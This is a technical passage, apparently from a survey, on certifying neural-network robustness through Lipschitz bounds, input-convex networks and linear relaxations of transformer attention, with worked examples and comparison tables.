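whose constant is at most (1 − α) + α = 1. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, set α to 1/N in a network with N layers, following earlier work. If f has a constant of 2 instead of 1, 24 such averages with α = 1/24 give a bound of (25/24)²⁴, or about 2.7. If it has a constant of 11, the bound is about 4,300. The remedy therefore works well only if the sublayers' own constants stay close to 1.

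Another remedy is to choose f so that it partly cancels x. The convex potential layer (CPL) computes

x − (2/‖W‖²)·WᵀReLU(Wx + b),

where ‖W‖ is the norm of W. Wherever this function has a slope, the slope is the matrix I − (2/‖W‖²)WᵀDW, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The eigenvalues of WᵀDW lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so those of the whole matrix lie between −1 and 1, and the layer's constant is at most 1. With one input, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|. The sum rule would give a constant of 3 for this function, but the true constant is 1.

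### How to build layers with a known constant

Spectral normalisation divides a weight matrix by its norm, which is usually estimated by power iteration. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose, which turns the vector toward the direction that the matrix stretches most. If the iteration stops early, it underestimates the norm, and the certificate is too large. For example, a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has norm 2, but starting from the vector (0.1, 1) gives a first estimate of about 1.01.

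Such errors have occurred in real software. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the code of GloRo, a well-known Lipschitz certifier. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius found counterexamples for more images than the code had left uncertified, so some of the certificates were wrong. Gram iteration avoids the problem with power iteration by approaching the norm from above.

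Dividing by the norm also shrinks the directions that the matrix didn't stretch. In the example, the second coordinate is multiplied by 0.5, so ten such layers would shrink it by a factor of about 1,000, which can leave very small margins. Orthogonal layers avoid this shrinking because they preserve every distance. This also makes the product of the norms equal to the exact Lipschitz constant of the affine part of the network.

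Designers have several ways to keep a layer orthogonal or nearly so:

- Parseval networks add a penalty on WᵀW − I to the training loss. This brings W close to an orthogonal matrix but doesn't guarantee that it gets there.
- Skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC) train an unconstrained matrix A and use the matrix exponential of A − Aᵀ as the weights. The result is always orthogonal. For a 2 × 2 matrix, it is a rotation.
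- Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) divide each column of an unconstrained matrix by a number large enough to keep the norm at or below 1.
- Block reflector layers (BRO) use the matrix I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which reverses the directions spanned by V and leaves those at right angles to them unchanged.

The activation function can also reduce the margin. ReLU turns every negative number into zero, which can bring two points closer together. GroupSort instead sorts the numbers within small groups. For groups of two, it turns (3, 5) into (5, 3), a vector of the same length.

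Sorting can also make the product rule exact for the toy network's score |x|. One layer maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2), GroupSort puts the larger number first, and the last layer subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2. The result is |x|. Every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so their product is also 1, which is the constant of |x|. The ReLU version computes the same function, but its product is 2.

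A network with known Lipschitz constants may still have margins too small for useful certificates. To encourage larger margins, Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2·cL to the score of every wrong class during training, where c is the radius they want to certify. With these higher scores, the network classifies a training image correctly only if its original margin is large enough to certify that radius.

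A lower Lipschitz constant can also make a network harder to attack, which is a separate benefit from making it easier to verify. Newhouse and colleagues compared two small CIFAR-10 classifiers that were both about 45% accurate. The one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 kept more of its accuracy under attack than the one with a bound of 7,618.8.

### Certified accuracy on images

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report the strongest recent results in *LipNeXt*. Their network uses orthogonal matrices, which each training update keeps orthogonal apart from small numerical errors. It replaces convolutions with shifts of the image. They prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the edges preserves all distances only when all it does is shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign.

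The table shows their comparison on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give certified accuracy at each Euclidean radius, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRO | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
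| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRO, extra images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, extra images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The extra training images come from a generative model. Adding them improved BRO more than making LipNeXt four times larger improved LipNeXt. Without them, the larger LipNeXt was more accurate than the smaller one but had lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Brau and colleagues report an estimate that doubling the training data adds about five percentage points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

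Lipschitz networks now also work on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A LipNeXt network with 2 billion parameters reached 57.0% accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. The best earlier network trained without extra images, a BRO network with 86 million parameters, reached 37.6% certified accuracy. Training the same design with extra images raised this to 40.7%, which removes much of LipNeXt's advantage. At a radius of 1, a separately trained 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt reached 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 14.2% for an earlier design.

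These certificates assume that the matrices are orthogonal. LipNeXt approximates the matrix exponential during training, corrects the accumulated error once per epoch, and uses 16-bit arithmetic. Brau and colleagues point out that the Lipschitz constant then depends on the numerical precision of the whole training process, as well as that of the final certificate.

### Comparison with IBP training

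The certified accuracies of Lipschitz networks and IBP-trained networks are not directly comparable, because Lipschitz networks are certified on balls around each input and IBP-trained networks on boxes. IBP training on CIFAR-10 commonly uses a box in which each of an image's 3,072 values can change by up to 2/255. If every value changes by 2/255, the Euclidean length of the change is √3072 × 2/255, or about 111/255. A ball needs at least this radius to contain the box.

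The largest radius in the table, 108/255, is just short of that. A ball of this radius contains the box of changes up to 1.95/255. Without extra images, the best Lipschitz network certified 49.0% of test images at this radius. Kaulen and colleagues certified 64.54% for changes of up to 2/255 with MTL-IBP, at an ordinary accuracy of 79.87%. On these results, IBP training is the better choice for an engineer who needs a guarantee for this box.

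The ball also contains changes that the box leaves out, such as a change of 108/255 to a single pixel value. An IBP certificate for the 2/255 box does not cover such a change, and the largest ball it covers has a radius of 2/255. The Lipschitz certificate would be more useful to engineers worried about large changes to a few pixels.

Lipschitz certificates also take far less computation. Once the constant is known, each image needs one run of the network, while the MTL-IBP proofs took 208 hours of branch-and-bound even with the shorter time limit. Kaulen and colleagues themselves argue that research on IBP training should aim for networks that need little computation to verify, instead of relying on longer and longer time limits to certify a few more images.

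## What do convex layers make easier to verify?

Finding a convex network's minimum over a box takes polynomial time, while finding its maximum is NP-hard. If a network's margin is convex, its minimum alone determines whether the network is robust on the box. A convex part can also certify a network that isn't convex throughout, when the layers before that part have a small known Lipschitz constant.

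### Building a convex network

Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, showed how to build a deep network that is convex in its input. Each layer computes

zᵢ₊₁ = ReLU(Uᵢzᵢ + Wᵢx + bᵢ),

where x is the network's input and zᵢ is the previous layer's output. The first layer has no Uz term. The entries of Uᵢ must be non-negative, while Wᵢ and bᵢ can have any signs.

The first layer applies ReLU to affine functions of x, so its outputs are convex. Each later layer adds up convex functions with non-negative weights, adds an affine function of x, and applies ReLU. These steps preserve convexity, and they still would if ReLU were replaced by any other convex activation function that never decreases.

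Ordinary networks don't need the Wᵢx terms in later layers, because they can carry an input through a hidden layer as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Convex networks can't use this method because the subtraction requires a negative weight on a hidden unit's output, which they don't allow.

The free weights on the input let a convex network compute functions that a network with only non-negative weights cannot, such as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the score of class B in the toy network. Amos and colleagues also describe a version that is convex in some inputs and unrestricted in the others. If a property lets only the convex inputs vary, a verifier can treat that version as fully convex.

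### Exact lower bounds

A linear program can find the minimum of a convex ReLU network over a box of inputs. It replaces each equation z = ReLU(a) with the inequalities z ≥ a and z ≥ 0, and minimises the output. The inequalities allow z to be larger than ReLU(a), but a larger z cannot lower the output because every later weight on z is non-negative. The program's minimum is therefore the network's true minimum.

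These inequalities are the two lower sides of the triangle relaxation, so the relaxation always gives exact lower bounds for a convex network. The network in the earlier example is convex. There, h₁ + h₂ ranged from 0 to 2 and the triangle relaxation gave 0 to 3, so only the upper bound was loose. The same is true of max(x, y) written as y + ReLU(x − y). Back-substitution also reaches the exact minimum if the verifier finds the best slopes for the lower lines.

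An incomplete verifier can apply a convex relaxation to an ordinary network, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes, but the network itself stays non-convex. The relaxed problem allows combinations of neuron values that no input produces. These combinations can make the lower bound too low for an ordinary network, but not for a convex one.

In *Provably Robust Machine Learning through Structure-Aware Computation*, Anderson (2024) instead rewrites ReLU networks using minimums and maximums of affine functions, which turns exact certification into an equivalent convex problem. Exact verification is NP-hard, so this conversion cannot be fast for every network unless P = NP.

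Amos and colleagues consider the linear program impractical and use gradient-based methods to find low points instead. A low point doesn't prove a lower bound, because there might be a lower one. But the tangent to a convex function at any point lies on or below the whole graph, so the tangent's minimum over the box is a sound lower bound. Finding that minimum takes a single calculation, because the tangent is linear.

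The tangent must be chosen carefully where the graph has a kink. In *Dual Certified White-Box Inference for Input Convex Neural Networks*, Liu, Hu and Peng (2026) give the example of max(x, −2x), which has its minimum at x = 0. Automatic differentiation, the standard way for software to compute slopes, may return a slope of 1 there. On the interval from −1 to 1, that tangent proves only that the function is at least −1. A slope of 0 is also valid at the kink, and it proves the exact minimum, 0. Their method computes all the valid slopes from the network's internal values and uses them to certify when a point is the global minimum.

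Convexity can also help verify a property over all inputs. *Fast and Reliable N−k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2024) uses a convex network f to predict whether a power grid could withstand the failure of several components. The network accepts a state if f(x) ≤ 0, and the states it accepts form a convex set. A verifier can check that all these states satisfy a linear safety limit by maximising a linear function over the set, which is a convex problem. If the check fails, the designer can rescale the network's parameters until it passes.

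### A convex network after a feature map

*Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) constrains two parts of a classifier. A feature map φ with a known Lipschitz constant transforms the input, and a convex network g turns the features into a score. The classifier predicts a "sensitive" class, such as malware, if the score is positive, and the other class otherwise.

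Suppose φ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and let ∇g be the gradient of g at φ(x), the vector of its slopes. If the input changes by δ, the tangent inequality gives

g(φ(x + δ)) ≥ g(φ(x)) + ∇g·(φ(x + δ) − φ(x)).

The last term can't be lower than −‖∇g‖\* times the distance that the features move. Here ‖∇g‖\* is the dual norm of the gradient, the most that g's tangent can change when the features move by a distance of 1. Since φ never increases distances, the features move by at most ‖δ‖, so

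g(φ(x + δ)) ≥ g(φ(x)) − ‖∇g‖\*·‖δ‖.

The score therefore stays positive for every change smaller than

g(φ(x))/‖∇g‖\*.

If φ has some other Lipschitz constant, the verifier divides the radius by it. The whole calculation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

For example, let g = 3ReLU(u₁) + 4ReLU(u₂) − 5, and let φ leave the input unchanged. At the input (3, 1), the score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8 and the gradient is (3, 4). The certified radius depends on how we measure the size of a change.

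| Size of the change | Dual norm of (3, 4) | Certified radius | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes | Largest entry, 4 | 2 | 2.33 |
| Euclidean length | Euclidean length, 5 | 1.6 | 1.67 |
| Largest single change | Sum of entries, 7 | 1.14 | 1.33 |

The certified radii are slightly too small because the second ReLU switches off before the score reaches zero, and the tangent ignores this.

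The convex certificate requires the slope at only one point, whereas an ordinary Lipschitz certificate requires a bound on the slope everywhere nearby. For example, the convex score x² − 1 has no finite global Lipschitz constant, but at x = 2 its value is 3 and its slope is 4, so the certified radius is 3/4 = 0.75, and the true radius is 1.

The feature map also removes a restriction on what the classifier can learn. Without it, the inputs assigned to the other class always form a convex set, so the classifier can't recognise a sensitive class that the other class surrounds. The toy network, whose margin is 1.5 − |x|, has such a sensitive class, and the map φ(x) = (x, |x|) makes it learnable. In terms of the two features (u, v), the margin is 1.5 − v, which is linear and so convex. Measured by the largest single change, φ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the certified radius at x = 0 is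 1.5, which is the exact distance to the decision boundary. The certificate is valid even though the margin isn't a convex function of x.

### Why only one class gets a certificate

To certify the other class, a verifier would have to prove that the score can't rise above zero. A tangent isn't enough because it only bounds the score from below. For the score x² − 1, the tangent at x = 0 is constant at −1, but the score is positive when x exceeds 1.

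A certificate for one class is enough when attackers want to cause only one kind of error. A spammer wants the filter to pass spam as legitimate, and has no reason to make legitimate email look like spam. The designer can shift the threshold to certify more of the sensitive class, but the classifier then misclassifies more of the other class.

With several classes, the designer can make the sensitive class's score convex and all the others concave, so that the sensitive class's margin over each other class is convex. Making every score convex doesn't help, because each margin is then a difference of two convex functions, which may not be convex.

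Another solution is to use two classifiers. Pfrommer and colleagues trained a feature-convex network to separate malware from clean files, then used an ordinary ResNet-18 to identify the type of malware. Together the networks reached 96.5% accuracy. The second network needs no constraints because its output doesn't affect the certificate, which guarantees only that malware won't be classified as clean.

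### Accuracy and certified radii

Pfrommer and colleagues tested their method on four two-class problems. The table also gives the accuracy of a network with orthogonal layers, which supports Lipschitz certificates for both classes.

| Task | Feature-convex accuracy | Orthogonal accuracy | Time per feature-convex certificate | Time per α,β-CROWN proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3 or 8 (MNIST) | 99.0% | 100% | 1.6 ms | 6.1 s |
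| Malware (Malimg) | 97.9% | Not tested | 3.0 ms | 6.1 s |
| Shirt or T-shirt (Fashion-MNIST) | 83.1% | 87.5% | 1.8 ms | 6.4 s |
| Cat or dog (CIFAR-10) | 68.0% | 76.1% | 1.8 ms | 9.1 s |

The times for α,β-CROWN come from a different, smaller network, so they don't show how long it would take on the feature-convex one.

Measured by the sum of absolute changes, the certified radii matched or exceeded those of every competing method. On Malimg, they were about 100 times larger than those from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each input and gives guarantees that hold only with high probability. Measured by Euclidean distance, they were generally slightly smaller than those from smoothing with Gaussian noise. The formula for the radius divides by a dual norm of the gradient, which helps to explain the difference. For the sum of absolute changes, this norm is the gradient's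 largest entry, which tends to shrink as an image gets more pixels. For the largest single change, it is the sum of all the entries.

The malware result is less useful than it sounds. Each pixel in a Malimg image represents one byte of a file, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a radius of 100 covers any changes to fewer than 100 bytes. But an attacker can reorder unrelated instructions, which changes many bytes without changing what the program does. The experiment also used one family of malware in place of clean files, because licences generally prevent researchers from sharing clean files.

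Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, argue that the size of the change is the wrong limit to place on malware attackers, who only need the program to keep working. They propose a monotone detector that uses features an attacker can raise but not easily lower, such as the number of sections in a file. If attackers have no way to lower those features, nothing they add can make a detected file look clean to the detector.

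Making a classifier convex can lower its accuracy. In a test of telling cats from dogs, a convex classifier that certified cats without the feature map reached only 73.4% accuracy on the training images and 57.3% on the test images, where guessing would give 50%. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that some convex network classifies every training image correctly, because no cat image is a weighted average of the dog images. But nobody had found such a network by training, and it might still do badly on new images.

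### Which combinations stay convex

A designer who makes only some layers convex needs to know when the whole network is convex.

| First part | Second part | Is the whole convex? |
|---|---|---|
| Affine | Convex | Always |
| Convex | Convex and never decreasing | Always |
| Convex | Convex but sometimes decreasing | Not always |
| Arbitrary | Convex | Not always |

The function ReLU(1 − |x|) shows that the last combination can be nonconvex. It equals 0 at x = −1 and x = 1 but 1 at x = 0, so its graph rises above the line segment joining the two outer points. Composing two convex functions can also give a nonconvex one. For example, applying the absolute value function to |x| − 1 gives ||x| − 1|, which has the same values at those three points.

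The same rules apply when a network runs repeatedly on its own output, for example to predict several steps ahead. *Real-Time Machine-Learning-Based Optimization Using Input Convex Long Short-Term Memory Network* (2023) notes that the weights on the input must then be non-negative too. After the first step, the input is itself a convex function, and a negative weight would make it concave.

Convexity still helps verification when an unconstrained block comes before the convex part. If the verifier can enclose the block's outputs in a box, it can find the exact minimum of the convex part over that box. This minimum is a sound lower bound for the whole network, though a loose box gives a loose bound. The feature-convex certificate works similarly, but uses a ball whose size comes from the Lipschitz constant of φ.

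### Differences of convex functions

Every ReLU network is the difference of two convex functions. If a and b are convex, then

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b,

and both terms on the right are convex. Sreekumar, Vitercik and colleagues (2026), in *DCEmbed*, use a construction by Awasthi and colleagues that applies this idea layer by layer to write any ReLU network as f = g − h. Since this form excludes no ReLU network, exact verification stays NP-hard.

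The decomposition is better suited to finding counterexamples than to proving that none exist. Replacing h with its tangent ĥ gives a convex upper bound, f ≤ g − ĥ. The verifier can minimise this bound, take a new tangent at the resulting point, and repeat. For the toy network's margin, g = 1.5 and h = |x|. On the box from −2 to 2, starting at x = 0.5, the tangent of h is x, so the upper bound is 1.5 − x. The bound is lowest at x = 2, which is a counterexample because the true margin there is −0.5. On the box from −1 to 1, the same search stops at x = 1 with a margin of 0.5, which doesn't rule out a lower margin elsewhere.

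Sreekumar and colleagues use this kind of search for planning problems in which a trained network replaces an expensive calculation. In their largest test of planning under uncertainty, the search reached the best solution about five times faster than Gurobi ML, which represents the network exactly. They call their method a local heuristic because it can't prove that its solution is the best.

A proof of robustness needs a lower bound on g − h, and therefore an upper bound on h, but convex functions are harder to bound from above than from below. The verifier can relax h, but h may be so much larger than f that even a small percentage error in its bound exceeds the margin. In the construction that Sreekumar and colleagues use, the weights in h come from products of the absolute values |W|, the same products that make IBP loose.

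A designer can avoid this construction by training g and h as separate convex networks, as *CDiNN* (2021) proposes. If h is also monotone, its maximum over a box is at the upper corner, and subtracting that maximum from the exact minimum of g gives a sound lower bound on g − h. The bound may still be loose, because g can reach its minimum and h its maximum at different inputs.

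## What goes wrong with the bounds at an attention layer?

Standard attention is not monotone, convex or globally Lipschitz, even with nonnegative weights. A ReLU acts on each number separately, but attention multiplies and divides numbers that all depend on the input. Each of these operations loosens the bounds, and loosens them more when the incoming bounds are already wide.

| Step | Monotone | Finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs | What separate bounds lose |
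|---|---|---|---|
| Query times key | Only while both stay non-negative | No | The link between the two factors |
| Softmax | No | Yes | The rule that the weights add up to 1 |
| Weight times value | Only while the value stays non-negative | No | The link between a token's weight and its value |
| Layer normalisation | No | No | The link between a coordinate and the standard deviation |

None of the four steps is convex.

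### Queries times keys

An attention score is a sum of products, each with one factor from a query and one from a key. Suppose x lies between a and b, and y lies between c and d. Then x − a and y − c can't be negative, and neither can their product. Multiplying out (x − a)(y − c) ≥ 0 gives a lower bound, and (x − a)(d − y) ≥ 0 gives an upper bound:

cx + ay − ac ≤ xy ≤ dx + ay − ad.

Both bounds are linear in x and y, so a verifier can use them in the same way as the two lines around a ReLU. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, introduced them for attention and proved that no other linear bounds have a smaller mean gap over the rectangle. The gap between xy and the lower bound is (x − a)(y − c). Its mean over the rectangle is

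(b − a)/2 × (d − c)/2,

the product of the two half-widths, and the upper bound has the same mean gap.

Errors from earlier layers therefore multiply. If the intervals for x and y are both ten times too wide, the gap for their product is 100 times too large, compared with ten times for an undecided ReLU. The gaps of the products in a score also add up. With keys of length 64 and half-widths of 0.1, the mean gap of a score is 64 × 0.01 = 0.64, or 0.08 after division by √64. With half-widths of 1, the scaled gap is 8, and the exponential in softmax turns an error of 8 into a factor of about 3,000.

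Constraints on earlier layers can therefore also help indirectly. If they halve the intervals for both queries and keys, the gap shrinks to a quarter of its size.

The bounds above touch the graph of xy along two edges of the rectangle. The other two edges give a second pair of bounds with the same mean gap, but the choice of bounds can matter a lot. When x and y both lie between −1 and 1, the first lower bound, −x − y − 1, falls to −3 at (1, 1), and the second, x + y − 1, falls to −3 at (−1, −1). Their average is the constant −1, which is the true minimum of xy.

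Any weighted average of the two is sound and has the same mean gap, so the mean gap is a poor guide to the final bound. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore used gradient descent to choose the average for each product, to raise the lower bound on the network's margin. They also derived curved bounds whose mean gap is two-thirds as large. But a verifier needs linear bounds, and the tangent planes to these curved bounds usually worked less well than the averages.

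Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, arrived at the same weighted averages from another direction. If U₁ and U₂ are the two upper bounds, the smaller of them is

min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂).

Replacing this ReLU with its lower line αz gives (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂. α,β-CROWN searches over the same kind of slope in an ordinary ReLU network, so existing methods for choosing α also work for attention.

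### Softmax

Suppose attention averages two tokens whose scores both lie between −1 and 1, and both tokens have the value 1. The output is a weighted average of 1 and 1, so it is always 1. But each weight can be anywhere from 1/(1 + e²), about 0.12, to about 0.88. A verifier that treats the weights as independent does not account for one falling when the other rises, so it adds these limits and gets an output between 0.24 and 1.76.

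Even the limits on a single weight take some care. If a verifier bounds the exponentials first, then their sum, and then the quotient, intervals give a weight between 0.07 and 3.69, although no weight can exceed 1. The score appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and intervals treat the two as unrelated. Dividing both by the numerator avoids this:

weight of token 1 = 1/(1 + e^(s₂ − s₁)),

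where s₁ and s₂ are the scores. This rises with s₁ and falls with s₂, so it is mixed monotone, and two evaluations give its exact range.

The rule about the sum can be restored in several ways. If p is the first token's weight and the values are v₁ and v₂, the output is

pv₁ + (1 − p)v₂ = v₂ + p(v₁ − v₂),

which gives exactly 1 in the example. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) notes that an earlier zonotope verifier adds the sum as an explicit constraint. A simple fallback is that an average never leaves the range of the numbers it averages, so the verifier can always cut the output's interval down to the range of the values.

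When the values are fixed and only the scores vary, the exact range of the output is easy to find. Raising a token's score raises the output if that token's value is above the current output, and lowers it if the value is below. The output is therefore largest when all tokens whose values exceed some threshold have their highest possible scores and the rest have their lowest. With n tokens, the verifier needs to try only about n thresholds. In a real network, though, the values vary together with the scores.

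Tighter bounds on softmax also help. The line joining two points on an exponential's graph lies above the curve between them, so replacing the exponentials in the softmax denominator with such lines gives a lower bound on the attention weight. This bound is convex, so any tangent to it is a sound linear lower bound. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) compared older linear bounds with ones taken from tangents to convex and concave bounds. On 500 test images of handwritten digits, verification with the tangent bounds succeeded in considerably more cases for three small attention networks. The tangent bounds also did better on a transformer that classifies film reviews.

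*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) takes a newer approach, enclosing softmax with polynomials. It uses polynomial zonotopes, whose noise terms can be multiplied together, so they can represent a product such as a query times a key exactly. But the number of terms grows, and the verifier must eventually merge some of them.

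Softmax is not a polynomial, so it still needs a polynomial approximation and a bound on the error. The usual choice, a Taylor polynomial, works only near its centre. With two scores, softmax depends on their difference t through 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and its Taylor series around t = 0 converges only while t is between −π and π. Xie and Alanwar instead use Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the function over the whole interval, however wide. So far they have tested this on small classifiers and controllers, not on language transformers.

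### Weights times values

If the softmax weights were fixed, attention's output would be linear in the values and would never fall as they rise. But changing a token usually changes both its weight and its value.

Suppose the query is fixed at 1, and each token's key and value both equal the token itself, so every weight matrix in this attention layer is just the number 1. With two tokens, the output is

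y = (x₁e^x₁ + x₂e^x₂)/(e^x₁ + e^x₂).

Attention can fail to be monotone even when the weights are non-negative. With x₂ fixed at 2, raising x₁ from −3 to 0 increases the first token's share of the attention from less than 1% to about 12%, and the output falls from about 1.97 to about 1.76.

The slope of the output y in x₁ is p₁(1 + x₁ − y), where p₁ is the first token's weight. The 1 comes from the token's larger value, and x₁ − y comes from the shift in weight towards a token whose value differs from the average. Raising x₁ therefore lowers the output whenever x₁ is more than 1 below y. Keeping all the tokens positive doesn't prevent this either, since raising x₁ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the output further, to about 1.73.

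Corner evaluation is unsound for attention. For x₁ between −3 and 2, the two ends give outputs of 1.97 and 2, but the minimum is about 1.72, at x₁ ≈ 0.72. The output is also not convex in x₁. Halfway between −3 and 0 it is about 1.90, which is above the average of the outputs at −3 and 0, 1.86.

### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

In *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, under Euclidean distance or the other usual distance measures. This is because attention multiplies tokens by one another. Softmax is not the cause, since on its own it never increases Euclidean distances.

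Their proof looks at a token equal to zero. Take three tokens, −c, 0 and c, and let the query, key and value all equal the token. The middle token's query is 0, so its scores are all 0 and it gives each token a weight of one-third. If the middle token rises slightly, its score for c rises and its score for −c falls, each in proportion to c. The weights shift accordingly, and they now multiply values that are also proportional to c. The slope of the middle output is

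1/3 + 2c²/3,

which is 1 for c = 1, 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100. In general, the slope grows with the variance of the tokens, which has no upper limit. Kim and Papamakarios's team also showed that adding constants to the queries and keys doesn't solve the problem, although a redesigned form of attention can.

Attention does have a finite constant if its inputs are bounded. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that when each of n tokens has a Euclidean length of at most R, the constant of a single head is at most

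√3·‖V‖·√(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n).

Here V is the matrix that produces the values, and A combines the query and key matrices, divided by the square root of the key dimension. If both V and A have norm 1, the bound is about 39 for 100 token vectors of length at most 1, and about 3,470 if their lengths can reach 10.

A bound of 39 is still large for a Lipschitz certificate, because the bounds of successive sublayers multiply. Twelve attention sublayers give about 10¹⁹, before counting the residual connections and feed-forward sublayers.

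The slope itself can grow with √n, not just the bound on it. Castin and colleagues show that if V is the identity matrix and n is not enormous compared with R, some inputs produce a slope of at least √(n − 1)/2, or about 5 for 100 tokens. Their measurements on the language models BERT and GPT-2 suggest that the condition on n always holds in practice.

For passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles, the local Lipschitz constant grew roughly as n^(1/4) with the number of tokens n in most of the measured layers, compared with close to √n for inputs built to be difficult. In the trained GPT-2, however, growth could exceed √n, apparently because longer inputs also had larger token vectors.

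These measurements don't certify anything by themselves, because each gives the slope at only one input. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* lists several bounds that hold within a ball around a given input, but these also grow with the length of the sequence and the size of the token vectors.

### Layer normalisation near zero variance

Layer normalisation keeps attention's inputs bounded. It gives a token with 256 coordinates a length of exactly √256 = 16, whatever the original length, before applying a learned scaling and shift. The formula from Castin and colleagues therefore applies to attention on every input, with an R that depends only on the network's parameters.

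But normalisation has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it divides by a standard deviation that can be arbitrarily close to zero. With two coordinates, it turns (0.001, −0.001) into (1, −1) and (−0.001, 0.001) into (−1, 1), which multiplies the distance between the two points by 1,000. If the coordinates are equal, the formula divides zero by zero.

Software usually prevents this by adding a small constant to the variance. With a constant of 0.00001, normalisation stretches distances by at most a factor of about 316, but 24 such layers would still contribute a factor of about 10⁶⁰ to a product of Lipschitz constants. RMS normalisation, a simpler version that divides each token by its length without subtracting the mean, has the same problem near the zero vector.

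Interval bounds can be loose even when the variance stays well above zero. Suppose a coordinate's difference from the mean lies between −1 and 1, and the standard deviation lies between 0.01 and 1. Dividing the intervals gives a range from −100 to 100. With 256 coordinates, no normalised coordinate can exceed √255, or about 16, in magnitude, because one large coordinate also raises the standard deviation. A verifier can cut the range to ±√255, but the resulting bounds give almost no information about how the output depends on the input.

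Normalisation isn't monotone either. Raising one coordinate raises the mean, which can lower all the others.

Most published results avoid the division in layer normalisation. Shi and colleagues removed the variance and only subtracted the mean, which tightened the bounds and left accuracy about the same. Liu and colleagues did the same, and the competition's ViT networks use batch normalisation instead. Certificates for these models do not show that a verifier could handle the same transformers with standard layer normalisation.

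### What transformer verifiers have proved

Shi and colleagues published the first verifier for transformers in 2020. Back-substitution is slow in attention layers because every output depends on every token, so the verifier must track all pairs of positions. The team instead pushed linear bounds forwards through attention and used back-substitution for the other layers. On small models trained on Yelp reviews, this took 26 seconds, compared with 140 for full back-substitution, and the average certified radius was almost identical. Forward bounds alone took 12 seconds but gave a certified radius about 37% smaller.

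The main experiment changed the embedding of a single word in Yelp reviews. The table gives average Euclidean radii over ten reviews. The last column is the distance to the closest vocabulary word that changes the predicted sentiment, so no sound method could certify a larger radius.

| Layers | IBP | Linear bounds | Closest word that changes the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
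| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Each extra layer shrank the certified radius by a factor of several hundred to more than a thousand with IBP, and by a factor of two or three with linear bounds. The distance in the last column barely changed, which suggests that the deeper models were harder to verify but not much less robust to word changes.

*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) extended zonotopes to transformers. Its multi-norm zonotopes can limit a group of noise terms together, by their Euclidean length or by the sum of their absolute values, which suits inputs that vary within a ball. The paper reported average certified radii 28 times larger than the previous best.

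Huang and colleagues describe the zonotope method as faster than Shi's but no more precise. The two accounts are compatible if they refer to different versions of Shi's method, since its faster versions give less precise bounds.

Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of optimising the product bounds. Their models had one to three attention layers and were about 92% accurate. They tested each model on 60 combinations of a Yelp review and a word position.

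| Layers | Average certified radius with fixed product bounds | With optimised averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.307 | 0.323 |
| 2 | 0.211 | 0.221 |
| 3 | 0.130 | 0.142 |

The gains are only about 5% to 9%, but they are consistent. With three layers, the optimised averages gave the largest radius in 58 of the 60 cases. These radii aren't directly comparable with those from 2020, because the models and reviews differ.

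For a three-layer model, checking one radius took up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 for the fixed bounds. Finding the largest certifiable radius took about 15 checks, so doing this for one word in one review could take 25 minutes. Only one token varies at the input, but attention spreads the change to every position by the second layer.

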